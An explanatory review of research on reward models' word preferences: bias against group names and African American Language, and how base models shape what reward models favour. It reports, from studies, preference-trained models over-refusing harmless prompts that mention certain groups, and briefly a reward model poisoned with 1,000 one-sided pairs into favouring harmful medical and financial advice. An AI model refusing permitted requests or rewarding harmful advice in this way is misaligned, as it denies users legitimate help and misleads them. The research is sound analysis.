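Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but R-Lla-8B's top item was "Sports bra" and F-Lla-8B-v0.1's was the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

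Agreement was higher among the volunteers' 100 favourite items (a tau of .19) than among their 100 least favourite (.08). Christian and colleagues connect this with the models' greater sensitivity to differences among good answers, which also appeared in the lexicon comparison. The volunteers ranked "the Holocaust" last, but most models ranked it considerably higher. Both taus are bound to be lower than .29, because items within each group of 100 are close together in the volunteers' ranking. The gap of .11 between them could also easily be chance, since two unrelated rankings of 100 items would typically have a tau about .07 away from zero.

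### Which gaps are larger than expected

Christian and colleagues list items that people ranked much higher than the models did. The last column shows how far down the models' ranking each item was, so 4% means about 4% of items ranked higher.

| Item | Volunteers' rank | Average model rank | Distance from the top in the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 | 4% |
| Technology | 47.5 | 633.5 | 8% |
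| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 | 53% |
| Sex | 69.5 | 2,022.5 | 27% |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 | 79% |
| Black people | about 203 | 6,591 | 88% |

The researchers conclude that reward models systematically undervalue nature, life and technology, possibly because the models learned about the world only from text. However, when two rankings agree only moderately, the top item in one will usually rank noticeably lower in the other. If the rankings have a tau of .29 and follow the bell-curve pattern used earlier to convert tau to a correlation, the volunteers' top item should rank between 350th and 800th in the models, depending on how the ten models are averaged. An item the volunteers ranked between 50th and 200th should rank about 1,000th to 2,000th.

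By this rough standard, the models did not undervalue "Universe" or "Technology". "Sex" scored slightly lower than expected, and "Electronics", "Human sexual activity" and "Black people" scored far lower. Moderate agreement alone is a poor explanation for gaps that large. Still, a few very large gaps would occur by chance among 7,530 items, and the researchers picked these examples because the gaps were large.

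The two items about sex also show how much wording matters. "Sex" and "Human sexual activity" mean nearly the same thing, and the volunteers ranked them close together, but the models ranked the longer phrase almost 4,000 places lower. Tabooness probably doesn't explain the gap, because the longer phrase is more clinical. The models may have ranked it lower because it is an unnatural answer to the question.

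### The volunteers and their question

EloEverything's users chose to visit the site and get no reward for answering sincerely. Christian and colleagues note that these users are not a representative sample. Users also upload the items, so the list reflects their interests.

The site's question also differs from the models' prompt, which asked for the greatest thing ever. The site asks "Which do you rank higher?" and leaves users to decide what "higher" means. They ranked "Gravity" 7th and "Breathing" about 16th, which suggests that many of them were judging importance. The models' top items were mostly words for feelings and ideals, such as "Hope" and "Happiness", which are more natural answers to their prompt. The difference in wording could therefore explain part of the disagreement without any fault in the models.

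Pictures may have especially influenced the volunteers' ranking of "Black people". A volunteer who sees a photograph of people beside one of a bike lane may feel that only one choice is decent. The models had to score "Black people" as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is, which is a strange answer for any group. Comparing the same model's scores for "Black people", "White people" and "Asian people" would be more informative than comparing the model with the volunteers, because it would show whether the model scores groups differently.

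### The lowest-scoring tokens

For the "greatest thing" prompt, R-Gem-2B's 22 lowest-scoring tokens include "rape", "massacres", "murderers" and "Hitler", along with profanity, slurs for gay men and people with intellectual disabilities, and a dated term for Black people. The list also includes "Blacks" and, for no obvious reason, "pathologist". All 22 scored between −9.25 and −9.63, so their order means little. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a labeller would prefer the highest-scoring token of the 22 to the lowest only about 59% of the time.

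R-Lla-3B comes from the same developer, but 18 of its 22 lowest-scoring tokens are pieces of program code. The other four are "raping", "jihadists", "homosexual" and "homosexuals". "Homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness strongly influenced R-Gem-2B, while training for helpfulness had more influence on R-Lla-3B. The two models differ in too many ways to tell whether this is right. They have different base models and probably had different training data. The developer, who publishes as Ray2333, first trained R-Gem-2B's predecessor on a mixture of preference datasets that included safety data, then trained R-Gem-2B itself on a dataset from the company Skywork. R-Lla-3B's apparent predecessor was trained on a different collection of about 700,000 preferences.

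The low scores for code are not a general feature of Llama-based models either. R-Lla-8B, also trained on Skywork data according to Ray2333's *GRM Llama3 8B rewardmodel ft*, gave its lowest scores to words such as "manslaughter", "terrorist", "genocide" and "murdering".

The remaining models' lowest-scoring tokens vary just as much. L-Lla-8B's are mostly profanity. S-Lla-8B-v0.2's include "Syria", "Crimea", "Venezuela" and "cigarettes", and F-Lla-8B-v0.1's include both "Democrats" and "Republicans". N-Gem-27B's lowest is a slur for people of Italian or Spanish descent, but "airlines" and "semesters" are not far above it.

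"Homophobic" scored near the bottom for five of the ten models when Christian and colleagues included only tokens that all the models share. People use the word to criticise prejudice, so hostility towards gay people can't explain its low score. These models may penalise any word associated with a sensitive subject, whatever view it expresses. The low scores for both main American parties also fit this explanation.

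### Four kinds of low-scoring word

Christian and colleagues discuss violence, profanity, slurs and group names together, but a low score means something different for each. Taboo ratings would help separate them, particularly alongside scores for the "worst thing" prompt. The table shows the pattern to expect from a model that works as its developers presumably want.

| Kind of word | Example | Likely taboo rating | As the best thing | As the worst thing |
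|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant but permitted | "massacre" | Low to moderate | Low | High |
| Profanity | "fuck" | High | Low | Low |
| Slur | Insult for an ethnic group | High, and very offensive | Low | Low |
| Neutral group name | "lesbians" | Low | Similar to other names for people | Low |

If a reward model scores unpleasant words higher as the worst thing than as the best, this would mean that it tracks pleasantness and understands the question. Most words for violence seem to follow this pattern, and "murder", "genocide" and "torture" score much higher as the worst thing. Sexual violence is a partial exception, because in two models "raping" is among the tokens with the lowest combined scores for "best" and "worst", although it names something terrible. Those models may avoid the subject even when it would be a suitable answer.

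Low scores for profanity under both prompts would suggest a penalty for offensive language itself. L-Lla-8B is the clearest case, because about half of the 20 tokens with its lowest combined scores are swear words or sexual insults. Whether such a penalty is a fault depends on what the model is for. Developers of a customer service chatbot would probably welcome it, but a novelist who wants help with dialogue might not.

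A slur is hardly ever a good answer to either question, so developers should want low scores under both. Slurs for trans people, Black people or people with intellectual disabilities appear near the bottom of the combined list in at least four models. The low scores would be a problem if they extended to answers that mention a slur for a good reason, such as to explain its history, but one-word answers can't test whether they do.

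Preference training probably contributes to these penalties, because taboo words did not stand out at the bottom of the combined lists for the Gemma language models. This evidence is limited, because a language model's least likely tokens are mostly code and foreign word fragments, which could easily displace slurs from the bottom of the lists.

Low scores for neutral group names are the most worrying, because neither unpleasantness nor tabooness would account for them. In the regression described earlier, these names should have large negative errors, meaning their scores are much lower than their ratings predict. Low scores for "Blacks" and "homosexuals" are harder to interpret, because many people find these words dated or disrespectful as nouns, even though they are not slurs. "Black people" and "lesbians" are therefore better tests.

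### Which group names score badly

The pattern is clearest in R-Gem-2B, where most of the 20 tokens with the lowest combined scores name ethnic, national, religious or sexual groups, and "Jews" is the lowest of all. An optimisation search for the lowest-scoring two-token answers also returned "Jews", beside a fragment of code, for both the "greatest" and the "worst" prompts.

R-Lla-3B's combined list includes "Jews", "Mexicans", "Muslims", "gays" and "lesbians". N-Gem-27B's includes "Arabs", "Tibetan", "Aboriginal" and "Palestinian". Several other models have few or no group names near the bottom.

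Christian and colleagues describe the pattern as a devaluation of minority groups. But R-Gem-2B's list also includes "Germans" and "Whites", and "Caucasian" is near the bottom for S-Gem-27B-v0.2. These models seem to give low scores to names of groups in general, although most of the examples are minorities.

Part of this disagreement has a reasonable explanation. Calling an ethnic group the worst thing ever is bigoted, and calling one the greatest thing ever sounds like a claim of superiority. Labellers would probably reject both answers, so a good reward model should give them low scores.

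This explanation is incomplete, because the names scored below meaningless tokens. A labeller might dislike "lesbians" as an answer to the "greatest thing" prompt but would be unlikely to prefer a bracket and three letters of code. The explanation also doesn't account for why minority names are more common on the lists. A researcher could separate these possibilities by scoring the names of many groups, including majorities, occupations and sports fans. If "Canadians" and "plumbers" scored as badly as "Jews", the models would probably be penalising any answer that names a group of people.

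### Do group names appear mostly in rejected answers?

Christian and colleagues think the likely cause is that group names appear disproportionately often in unsafe or rejected answers in the training data. They compare this with hate speech detection, where earlier researchers found that classifiers wrongly flagged harmless text containing words such as "Muslim" or "mosque". Those words had appeared too often in hateful training examples and too rarely in ordinary ones.

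The comparison is plausible but imperfect, because a hate speech classifier learns from single texts and a reward model learns from pairs. Suppose, as a simplification, that a reward model adds up a weight for every word in an answer. Let $\theta_g$ be the weight of a group name, $n_g(y)$ the number of times it appears in answer $y$, and $p$ the probability that the model gives to the labeller's actual choice. Each training pair then changes the weight by an amount proportional to

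$$(1-p)\,\big(n_g(y^+) - n_g(y^-)\big),$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. If both answers use the name equally often, its weight doesn't change, however hateful the conversation is. The name becomes a negative sign only if it appears more often in rejected answers than in preferred answers to the same prompts.

If someone asks for an insulting joke about Muslims, one answer may tell the joke and use the word "Muslims" three times, while the other says only that it can't help. A labeller who sensibly prefers the refusal could easily also teach the reward model, unintentionally, to give higher scores to answers without that word.

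The closest check of real training data is *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), which examined a preference dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. For about 73% of the dataset, workers asked a chatbot for help and chose the more helpful answer. For the rest, they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful of two. Of 50 terms for social groups counted in the prompts, "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harm part, while "old", "young" and "American" were more common in the helpfulness part.

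They also read about 4,200 of the answers that workers had preferred as less harmful. Only 11.8% refused for a good reason or explained the problem. Another 43.7% were harmful themselves, chosen only because the alternative was worse. The remaining 44.5% were unhelpful, such as nonsense or a statement that the chatbot didn't understand. Unhelpful answers like these presumably rarely repeat a group's name, so they could produce the imbalance that Christian and colleagues suspect. Testing this would require counting the names in preferred and rejected answers, but Chehbouni and colleagues counted them in prompts.

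To test whether prompts with group names change what a model learns, the researchers trained three small language models on the full dataset, then trained new copies without the conversations whose prompts contained any of the 50 terms. The table shows how often each model refused harmless and harmful prompts.

| Language model | Harmless prompts, full data | Harmless prompts, terms removed | Harmful prompts, full data | Harmful prompts, terms removed |
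|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 34% | 23% | 61% | 49% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16% | 17% | 44% | 39% |
| OPT 2.7B | 26% | 21% | 63% | 59% |

Removing these conversations made two of the three models less likely to refuse harmless prompts. On a second set of prompts that differed only in the group mentioned, GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of harmless prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 20% for "older" and 30% for "young". The refusal rates broadly followed the differences in the training prompts.

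This is good evidence that preference data can teach a model to be wary of particular groups, but it doesn't settle the cause of the low reward scores. All three models also refused fewer harmful prompts after the filtering, so some of the change may come from having less safety data. The researchers also trained language models directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model, and measured reactions to names in prompts rather than scores for names in answers.

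Two other analyses of Anthropic's data compare preferred and rejected answers, though neither counts group names. One of them, *SEAL* (2024), a study of how reward models learn values, found discriminatory content in 2.4% of rejected answers and 1.3% of preferred ones, insults in 1.1% and 0.4%, and sexually explicit content in 0.7% and 0.3%. These differences are in the right direction but small, with about 1,800 more discriminatory answers on the rejected side among 160,800 pairs. A rare word might still get most of its training signal from those pairs.

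*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) used an automatic toxicity detector and found that labellers were more likely to reject answers with higher toxicity scores, although the scores of preferred and rejected answers overlapped substantially. The detector could be oversensitive to group names, like the hate speech classifiers, so we can't tell from this result whether labellers objected to the content or the detector reacted to the names.

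Both analyses found that refusals were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. This seems to contradict the idea that labellers preferred refusals that named no group to harmful answers that did. However, labellers may have preferred refusals in the part about harm and disliked them in the part about helpfulness, and the two tendencies would cancel out in the total. The share of refusals was 4.8% in *SEAL* and about 72% in the other analysis, so the two must have defined refusals very differently.

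Nobody appears to have directly checked the training data for these reward models by counting how often each group name appears in preferred and rejected answers to the same prompts, at least in published work. The Skywork data seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ray2333 used versions of it for the final training of both R-Gem-2B and R-Lla-8B, but the combined list for R-Lla-8B contains almost no neutral group names. The cause could instead be R-Gem-2B's earlier training data, its base model or the way these interact.

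### African American Language

Reward models could also disadvantage a group by penalising the way its members write. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested this for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. The paper cites earlier research which found that people and classifiers were more likely to label tweets in this variety as offensive.

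The researchers used a set of rules to translate 1,843 RewardBench prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, from mainstream English. They then tested whether 17 reward models still gave the preferred answer the higher score. Accuracy fell for every model, by four percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 of them. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly scored a refusal higher in mainstream English but scored the answer "1234" higher in the translated version.

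All 17 models also scored mainstream answers higher than their translations into African American Language. The average difference ranged from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. Mainstream answers still scored higher when the prompt was in African American Language.

The results for text written by people were much less consistent. Mire and colleagues used 2,365 passages of African American Language, mostly tweets, each paired with a mainstream version written by a person. Six models scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, while nine scored the African American Language passages significantly higher. In a separate analysis that used a continuous measure of dialect, nine of the 17 models gave lower scores to more strongly African American text.

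The translation rules may explain much of this difference. They produced spellings such as "rememba" and "divusity", and in an earlier evaluation, students who spoke African American Language rated the naturalness of such spellings at only 3.01 out of 5. A reward model could penalise text like this because it looks misspelled. The human-written passages have a different weakness, as they came without prompts, and reward models are rarely given responses without them. The study therefore gives good evidence that reward models handle unfamiliar spelling and grammar badly, but only mixed evidence that they penalise the dialect itself.

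Three of the 17 models came from Ray2333, and one was trained on the same mixture of datasets as R-Gem-2B's predecessor. All three favoured the African American versions of the human-written passages. If the low scores for names such as "Blacks" came from a general bias against anything associated with Black people, the opposite result would be more likely.

Mire and colleagues also checked the training data, using a classifier that estimates how closely a text resembles African American Language. The average was between .05 and .08 for the preference datasets they could examine, compared with .39 for the human-written passages. The dialect's rarity in preference data could explain why the models judge it less accurately. Christian and colleagues propose a different problem for group names, which is that they appear in the data but mostly in rejected answers.

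Group names and dialect may also affect finished language models differently. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that requests for clarification, which it counts as refusals, were much more common when a prompt stated the user's identity. The study attributes these requests to the mention of identity because unclear prompts did not explain the pattern. This is consistent with models learning to be cautious around the names of groups.

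### Is a low score a form of erasure?

Christian and colleagues argue that low scores for group names and sexual terms could cause "linguistic erasure". People can tell whether a word such as "lesbian" is appropriate in a particular sentence. If a reward model can't, an attempt to protect lesbians from abuse may lead it to give the word a low score everywhere, and a chatbot trained on its scores may then avoid mentioning lesbians at all.

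Simpler methods have had similar effects. In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) review earlier research and point out that blocklists, which stop a system from using certain words, can also prevent it from discussing race.

Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who claims erasure should specify six things. Some are easy to supply for the reward model results. The target is a group such as Black people, the object of analysis is the model's scores, and the background conditions are the long history of leaving such groups out of public life. The de-emphasis, meaning how the target receives less attention, is the low rank of the group's name.

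The other two requirements are much harder to meet. The first is base knowledge, the information that an answer should reflect. A summary of a meeting should mention everyone who contributed, so leaving someone out can be erasure. There is no comparable expectation for an answer about the greatest thing ever, so answering "love" doesn't erase anybody. The second is a better alternative to compare with the actual result. EloEverything's ranking could serve as one, but its volunteers are unrepresentative, and few people would want a chatbot to name an ethnic group as the greatest thing ever.

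The argument would be stronger for longer answers that clearly should mention a particular group. For example, a researcher could use a reward model to score two otherwise equally good short histories of jazz, one that mentions Black musicians and one that leaves them out. If the model consistently scored the second higher, it would be obvious what information was missing and which answer was better.

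## Training experiments on where word preferences come from

For the "greatest thing" prompt, R-Gem-2B gives its highest score to "LOVE" and R-Lla-3B to "freedom". Their preference data or their base models could explain the difference. To separate these explanations, Christian and colleagues (2026) checked whether the difference extends to other words and other reward models, looked for it in the underlying language models, and then trained their own reward models, varying only the base model.

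### Dictionaries of value words

Christian and colleagues took their words from two dictionaries that psychologists had compiled for analysing texts. The Big Two dictionary (2019) lists words for agency, the pursuit of individual goals (such as "success" and "ability"), and communion, the forming of relationships (such as "friendship" and "support"). It builds on research into gender bias, which found that letters of recommendation describe women as more communal and less agentic than men. The Moral Foundations Dictionary 2 (2020) covers five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It lists virtues and vices separately, and the researchers used only the virtues.

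Like the BING lexicon, these dictionaries record how experts sorted words into categories, not how the words make people feel. Every word on a list counts equally, so "love" scores no higher as a communal word than "neighbors". The list of authority virtues includes "honor" and "respect" but also "obedience" and "compliance", which ordinary raters would probably find much less pleasant. Psychologists validate such dictionaries on whole texts, for example by checking that the results agree with experiments or with people's descriptions of themselves, which is weak evidence about any single word.

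### Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models

Christian and colleagues tested the same ten reward models as in 2025, six with a Llama base and four with a Gemma base. Each model scored the dictionary words as answers to 27 positive and 27 negative prompts. They then ranked the scores and compared the median rank of each category. The table shows which group of models ranked each category higher.

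| Words | Positive prompts | Negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama | Gemma |
| Communion | Gemma | Llama |
| Care | Gemma | Llama |
| Authority | Llama | Llama |
| Loyalty | Gemma | Gemma |
| Sanctity | Gemma | Gemma |
| Fairness | Llama | No clear difference |

The group of models that ranks agency, communion and care words higher as the best thing ranks them lower as the worst thing, as a difference in values would produce. Authority, loyalty and sanctity words don't follow this pattern. If Gemma-based models rank loyalty words higher under both kinds of prompt, the ranking can't reflect a stronger preference for loyalty. These models may just score such words highly as answers to any question of this kind.

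The agency and communion differences had Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43, where *d* is the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations. If the ranks follow a bell curve, a rank drawn at random from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap heavily.

Even in Llama-based models, communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. The averages for Gemma-based models were 5 and 0.

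This comparison can't show that the base model causes the difference, because model size could explain some of it. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based model has more than 8 billion. The paper also reports p-values below .001, which look too low for a sample of ten models. Ten models can be divided into groups of four and six in only 210 ways, so shuffling models between the groups can't give a p-value below about .005. The tests presumably counted each combination of model and prompt as a separate model.

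Pleasantness could produce the same pattern. If communion words are more pleasant on average than agency words, and scores follow valence more closely in Gemma-based models, communion words would rank higher in those models under positive prompts and lower under negative ones, as Christian and colleagues found. The two groups of models would then differ in how strongly their scores depend on pleasantness, not in which values they favour. Adding the valence ratings by Warriner and colleagues to the regression would test this. Dominance ratings would also be worth adding, because agency words may make people feel in control.

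### Base model and leaderboard position

An earlier analysis had already hinted that base models matter. In 2025, Christian and colleagues calculated Kendall's tau between the token rankings of the ten models, then tried to predict it from four kinds of similarity: base model, developer, number of parameters and position on the RewardBench leaderboard. They defined similarity in leaderboard position as

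$$\frac{1}{1+|\text{rank}_i-\text{rank}_j|},$$

so neighbours score 0.5 and models nine places apart score 0.1. Each kind of similarity predicted tau when tested alone. The best combination, base model and leaderboard position, explained 80% of the variance.

Leaderboard position had a much larger coefficient (.69) than the base model (.05). The 2026 paper adds that the base model alone explains 27%. The two effects are hard to separate because they overlap. In the January 2025 leaderboard, every pair of these models within four places of each other had the same base family.

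The 80% may be too high as well. The researchers used the "flattened" table of correlations and don't mention leaving out its diagonal, which compares each model with itself. On the diagonal, tau and leaderboard similarity both equal 1, whereas two different models never have a leaderboard similarity above 0.5. Including the diagonal would improve the fit and attribute most of the fit to leaderboard position.

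### The same split in the base models

If reward models inherit the split, it should already exist in their base models. A language model gives every token a probability of coming next, so Christian and colleagues could rank words by probability instead of reward score. They gave the 54 prompts to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the base models of R-Gem-2B and R-Lla-3B, and ranked 82 nouns from the Big Two dictionary. Under positive prompts, agency words ranked higher in Llama and communion words higher in Gemma. Negative prompts reversed both differences.

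The split appeared in both the pretrained version of each model, which has learned only to predict text, and the instruction-tuned version, which has had further training to answer requests. Since the pretrained versions show the split, neither the reward model developer's preference data nor the instruction tuning by Google and Meta can be its only source.

Instruction tuning does change some other preferences. In their 2025 paper, Christian and colleagues listed the most likely first tokens of Gemma's replies to the "greatest thing" prompt. "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" were near the top for the pretrained models but not for the instruction-tuned models or the reward models.

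### A score for the difference between two language models

The 82 nouns came from a dictionary of agency and communion, so they could reveal only that kind of difference. To search the whole vocabulary, the researchers treated the difference between two language models as a reward model. In the standard theory, training against a reward $r$ changes the base model's probabilities to

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

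where $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt.

For almost any two language models, a researcher can calculate the reward that would turn the first into the second, even if the second was never trained from the first. If the first is Gemma and the second is Llama, the answers with the highest implied reward are those that Llama is many times more likely to give than Gemma.

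In practice, this log ratio gives extreme values to tokens that neither model would ever write. The researchers therefore multiplied it by the token's average probability in the two models, a measure they call the mixture-weighted log ratio (MWLR):

$$\text{MWLR}=\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q-\log p),$$

where $p$ is the token's probability in the first model and $q$ its probability in the second. The probabilities in this example are invented.

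| Token | $p$ (Gemma) | $q$ (Llama) | $\log q-\log p$ | MWLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "freedom" | .05 | .40 | 2.08 | 0.47 |
| "love" | .60 | .20 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| Code fragment | 0.000000000001 | 0.000000001 | 6.91 | 0.000000003 |

The code fragment differs most between the models by the plain log ratio, although both give it a negligible probability. Weighting reduces its score to almost nothing and puts "freedom" at the top and "love" at the bottom. Swapping the two models changes only the signs of the scores. Christian and colleagues chose the weighted measure over several alternatives after testing which ones could recover a preference they had planted in a model.

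The real results resemble the invented ones. For the "greatest thing" prompt, with the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B as the first model and Llama 3.2 3B as the second, "Freedom" scored highest of 85,517 tokens, at 0.50. "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.39, above only a pair of asterisks, which chatbots use to format bold text.

The researchers then compared each of three Gemma 2 models with each of seven Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons. A difference in size therefore can't explain why Llama leans towards "freedom" and Gemma towards "love".

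The gap between the two words grew with model size in almost every case. Larger models may not have stronger preferences about freedom and love, though, because MWLR also grows when a model becomes more certain of an answer it already favoured. With Llama 3.2 3B as the second model, the score for "Love" fell from −0.39 against the smallest Gemma model to −0.64 against the largest. If Llama gave "Love" a probability of 40%, a rise in Gemma's probability from 77% to nearly 100% would produce that change.

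The full list also supports a narrower claim than a general split between agency and communion. The tokens that most distinguish Llama from Gemma include "Friend" and "Har", which is probably the start of "Harmony", and both suggest communion. Much of the measured difference may come from the words "freedom" and "love" alone.

### Training on identical preferences

Christian and colleagues tested whether reward models lose their base models' preferences during training. They trained reward models from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with the same preference data, loss function, learning rate and batch size, making two passes through the data for each model.

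One dataset, Skywork, has about 77,000 pairs of answers. The other, Unified Feedback, has about 850,000, and the researchers used subsets of about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps and used that copy to score its entire vocabulary as answers to the "greatest thing" prompt.

With Skywork, agency words ranked higher in the Llama-based model and communion words ranked higher in the Gemma-based one. The gap between the models was widest in the first saved copies, narrowed over the first four, and then stayed roughly constant. The first copies were saved after training on about 16,000 pairs, so the gap may have been wider at the start. By step 4,000 of 9,578, the Llama-based model ranked about 88% of token pairs in the same order as at the end of training, and the Gemma-based model about 93%.

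Training moved the two models in opposite directions. In the Gemma-based model, "choice" rose while "neighbors", "teachers" and "volunteers" fell. In the Llama-based model, "families" and "marriages" rose while "accuracy" and "decision" fell. One would expect this if the preference data pulled both models towards the same ranking but had too little influence to get them there.

Their highest-scoring tokens also remained quite different. At the end of training on Skywork, the Gemma-based model's top five were forms of "Wonder", "sonder" and "Possibility", while the Llama-based model's included "groot", "LOVE" and ".SUCCESS". "Sonder" already topped the Gemma-based list in the first saved copy. Its puzzlingly high rank in R-Gem-2B may therefore come more from Gemma than from labellers, although Llama's vocabulary may not contain the word as a single token, which would keep it off the Llama-based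 list.

More preference data reduced the gap between Gemma and Llama, and the choice of dataset made little difference. Christian and colleagues estimate that it took about 100,000 preference pairs or more to mitigate the gap.

This estimate doesn't apply to every base model. In an exploratory test, the researchers repeated the training with Qwen2.5 3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The resulting reward model leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the Llama-based model did not narrow during training on Skywork, and may have widened. The gap also remained after training on 106,000 pairs of Unified Feedback.

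Ray2333's reward models show a large gap between Gemma and Llama even after training on more than 630,000 pairs. But Ray2333 used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which could preserve its word preferences too. The Gemma-based and Llama-based models may also have learned from different data.

### What identical training can and can't establish

The controlled runs are much better evidence than the comparison of ten existing models, because every base model was trained on the same choices by labellers. The split is unlikely to be due to chance, since it recurred with two datasets and several amounts of data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which traced cognitive biases in language models mainly to pretraining, also found that randomness in training caused only small variations between runs.

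The runs don't show which feature of the base model is responsible, because switching between Gemma and Llama changes the training text, vocabulary, architecture and instruction tuning all at once. Instruction tuning is unlikely to be the sole cause, since the split also appears in the pretrained versions. The training text is the most plausible remaining candidate, but testing it would require pretraining two otherwise identical models on different text, which takes far more compute than training a reward model.

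The training method may have made the inheritance look stronger. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the base model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of new ones. This limits how far a model can move from its starting point. Training all the weights might close more of the gap with the same number of pairs.

The reward models in these runs were also small (2 to 3 billion parameters), and the researchers tracked only agency and communion during training. They note that a model may need even more data to lose its base model's preferences on many values at once. Valence, arousal and tabooness could behave differently. Labellers who penalise obscenity probably do so fairly consistently, so preference data might change the scores of taboo words much faster than it changes how "freedom" and "love" rank against each other. The saved models are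 public, so researchers could check this without new training.

The base models all date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that instruction tuning shifted values more in newer generations of language models, including more in Qwen3 than in Qwen2.5. If this also holds for other model families, pretraining may now have less influence on the models that reward model developers start from.

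### Similar results in language models

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a comparable pattern in language models. They adapted an experiment on politeness. In one example, someone asks what a speaker thought of their cake. The speaker privately rates the cake from one to five stars, and the language model chooses one of eight replies. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative, to being kind and to how the speaker comes across.

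The researchers trained models using all eight combinations of two base models (Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), two preference datasets and two training methods. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. As expected, the models gave more weight to information after training on a dataset that rewards truthfulness and following instructions, and more weight to kindness after training on Anthropic's data about helpfulness and harmlessness. But Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama with both datasets, and the two models never converged.

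Murthy and colleagues cautiously conclude that the base model may matter more than the dataset or the method. However, half of the combinations used the same reward model, F-Lla-8B-v0.1 from the study of ten reward models. It has a Llama base and was trained on parts of both datasets, so those combinations differed less in their preference data than the design suggests.

Qwen gave slightly less weight to kindness than Llama in this experiment, yet the Qwen-based reward model in the study by Christian and colleagues ranked communion words higher than the Llama-based one did. These results don't contradict each other, because the models differ in size and the tasks differ even more. But evidently a high rank for words such as "friendship" doesn't reliably indicate that a model will choose kind replies.

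### How quickly preference data can change a model

Other experiments found that training after pretraining had much larger effects. The LessWrong post *where do llm values come from* followed Olmo 3 7B, an open language model, through each stage of its training and ranked 265 values by how strongly the model's answers expressed them. The ranking changed most when the model learned from example answers and when it learned from preference pairs, and much less during the final stage of reinforcement learning.

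In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of training on example answers from those of training on preference pairs. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. Training on example answers changed the models' positions quickly. On immigration, one set of examples raised the probability of a neutral answer from a Llama model by 38 percentage points, while another set raised it by 1.

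Standard preference data had less effect afterwards, though with one training method it still raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues explain the generally small changes by showing that preferred and rejected answers in common datasets express nearly the same values. When they built a dataset in which the two answers clearly differed in values, preference training could change the models' positions.

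The same explanation could account for the lasting gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models. As with the group names discussed earlier, if preferred and rejected answers mention freedom equally often, training may not change the base model's preference for "freedom", no matter how many pairs the dataset contains.

A small amount of one-sided data can have a much larger effect. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models trained from Llama 3.1 8B on only 1,000 pairs of answers that favoured harmful medical or financial advice. On 799 new pairs covering eight subjects, the model trained on medical advice scored the harmful answer higher 88% of the time, and the model trained on financial advice did so 96% of the time. The original language model gave the harmful answer the higher probability in only 25% of the pairs. Probabilities and reward scores aren't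 quite the same measure, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The estimate of 100,000 pairs therefore applies only to general-purpose preference data. Skywork and Unified Feedback presumably contain few pairs that differ mainly in whether the answer stresses independence or relationships. A few thousand pairs written to contrast the two might close the gap sooner than another 100,000 ordinary ones.

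## Do a reward model's preferred words appear in what language models write?

The split between "freedom" and "love" in reward models matters mainly if chatbots pick it up when developers train them on the scores. For one-word answers, the standard theory predicts exactly how far a reward shifts a word's probability. For ordinary prose, the evidence comes mostly from words that chatbots visibly overuse, such as "delve", and researchers disagree about which stage of training causes the overuse.

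### How a reward changes a word's probability

During this training, a chatbot earns reward for high-scoring answers and pays a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. The best compromise between the two follows the formula given earlier, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. For two answers to the same prompt, the rescaling cancels out, and the odds of A over B become

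$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(B)}\,e^{\beta\,(r(A)-r(B))}.$$

Suppose the starting model answers with word A 5% of the time and word B 20% of the time, and A's reward is 2 points higher than B's. The odds of A over B start at 0.25. With $\beta=1$, they rise to 0.25 × 7.39, or about 1.85, so A becomes more likely than B. With $\beta=0.1$, they rise only to about 0.31.

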